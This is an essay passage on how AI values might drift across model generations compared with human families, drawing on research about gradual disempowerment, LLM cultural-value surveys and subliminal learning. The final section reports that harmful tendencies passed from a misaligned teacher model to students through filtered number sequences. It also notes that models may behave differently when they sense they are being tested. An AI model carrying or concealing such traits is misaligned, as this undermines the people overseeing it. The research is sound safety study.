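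Power better explains why unusual values are less worrying in a child than in an AI. The child is one person among billions and has to live with the rest, while the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario controls everything. How closely a successor's values must match ours therefore depends on how much it can do alone.

### Culture that no longer needs people

Large numbers of less powerful AIs could cause a different problem. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human participation. A custom survives only if people learn it and pass it on, so a culture that badly harms its members tends to die out with them. If AIs produce much of a society's culture and increasingly consume it too, ideas could spread without being good for people or even appealing to them.

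This weakens the comparison with human succession. Whatever kept benevolence at the top of human priorities worked through people who depended on each other and raised children. Those conditions held through every earlier change of values, but they may not hold in a culture that AIs pass to each other. However, this argument is a forecast about how societies might work, and the survey evidence on families cannot confirm or refute it.

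### What models say they value

Yan Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, gave standard value survey questions to five OpenAI large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compared the answers with survey data from 107 countries and territories. By default, the models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told the newer models to answer as someone from a particular country, the match improved for 71 to 81 percent of countries. These models are now old, but the question of which human population an AI should resemble remains.

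Answers also change between versions. *"Turning right"?* (2025), by Yifei Liu and colleagues, reports that later versions of the models behind ChatGPT gave more right-wing answers to a political test than earlier ones, though they remained on the libertarian left. Converting this shift into standard deviations to compare it with human drift would be misleading, because the spread among a thousand answers from one model reflects randomness in how it produces text, whereas the spread among a thousand people reflects real differences between them.

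There are stronger reasons to distrust such surveys. Ariba Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that models' apparent cultural values varied greatly with the format of the questions. A model's agreement with a culture on some issues also failed to predict its agreement on others. Researchers can check people's answers by asking again later, but this works poorly for a model, which may answer the same wording the same way every time and still change its answer when the options are reordered.

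Developers also train models to give answers that people approve of, and the training text includes discussions of surveys and their results. A model can therefore describe what Danes or Egyptians value without that description affecting how it runs a business or writes software. Researchers can compare what people say about religion with how often they go to church. The equivalent for AIs is to observe their behaviour across many situations, including some in which the model has no sign that anyone is testing it.

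Even if future surveys found that models and people increasingly agreed, the result would be hard to interpret, because people might have changed their views to match the models'. Parents sometimes adopt their children's views, and people who talk to a model every day may likewise adopt its views.

### Traits that pass between models

Developers often train one model on text produced by another, which is the closest AI equivalent of learning from a parent. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues tested whether a preference could pass on through unrelated text. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student", a copy of the same original model, on those numbers alone. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards.

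Harmful tendencies passed on in the same way. The researchers trained a teacher to write insecure computer code, which made it broadly harmful. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but students trained on the remaining numbers still sometimes gave violent or destructive answers to ordinary questions.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different original models. This suggests that the numbers carried patterns specific to one model's internal structure, rather than a hidden message any reader could learn to detect. Parents have no comparable way to give a child a preference, such as a love of owls, through random numbers.

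Transmission between closely related models can therefore be stronger than in most human families, and harder to observe. That would help developers preserve a trait they wanted, but it would preserve a fault just as well. Removing every visible trace of the fault from the training text might not prevent the fault from being passed on.
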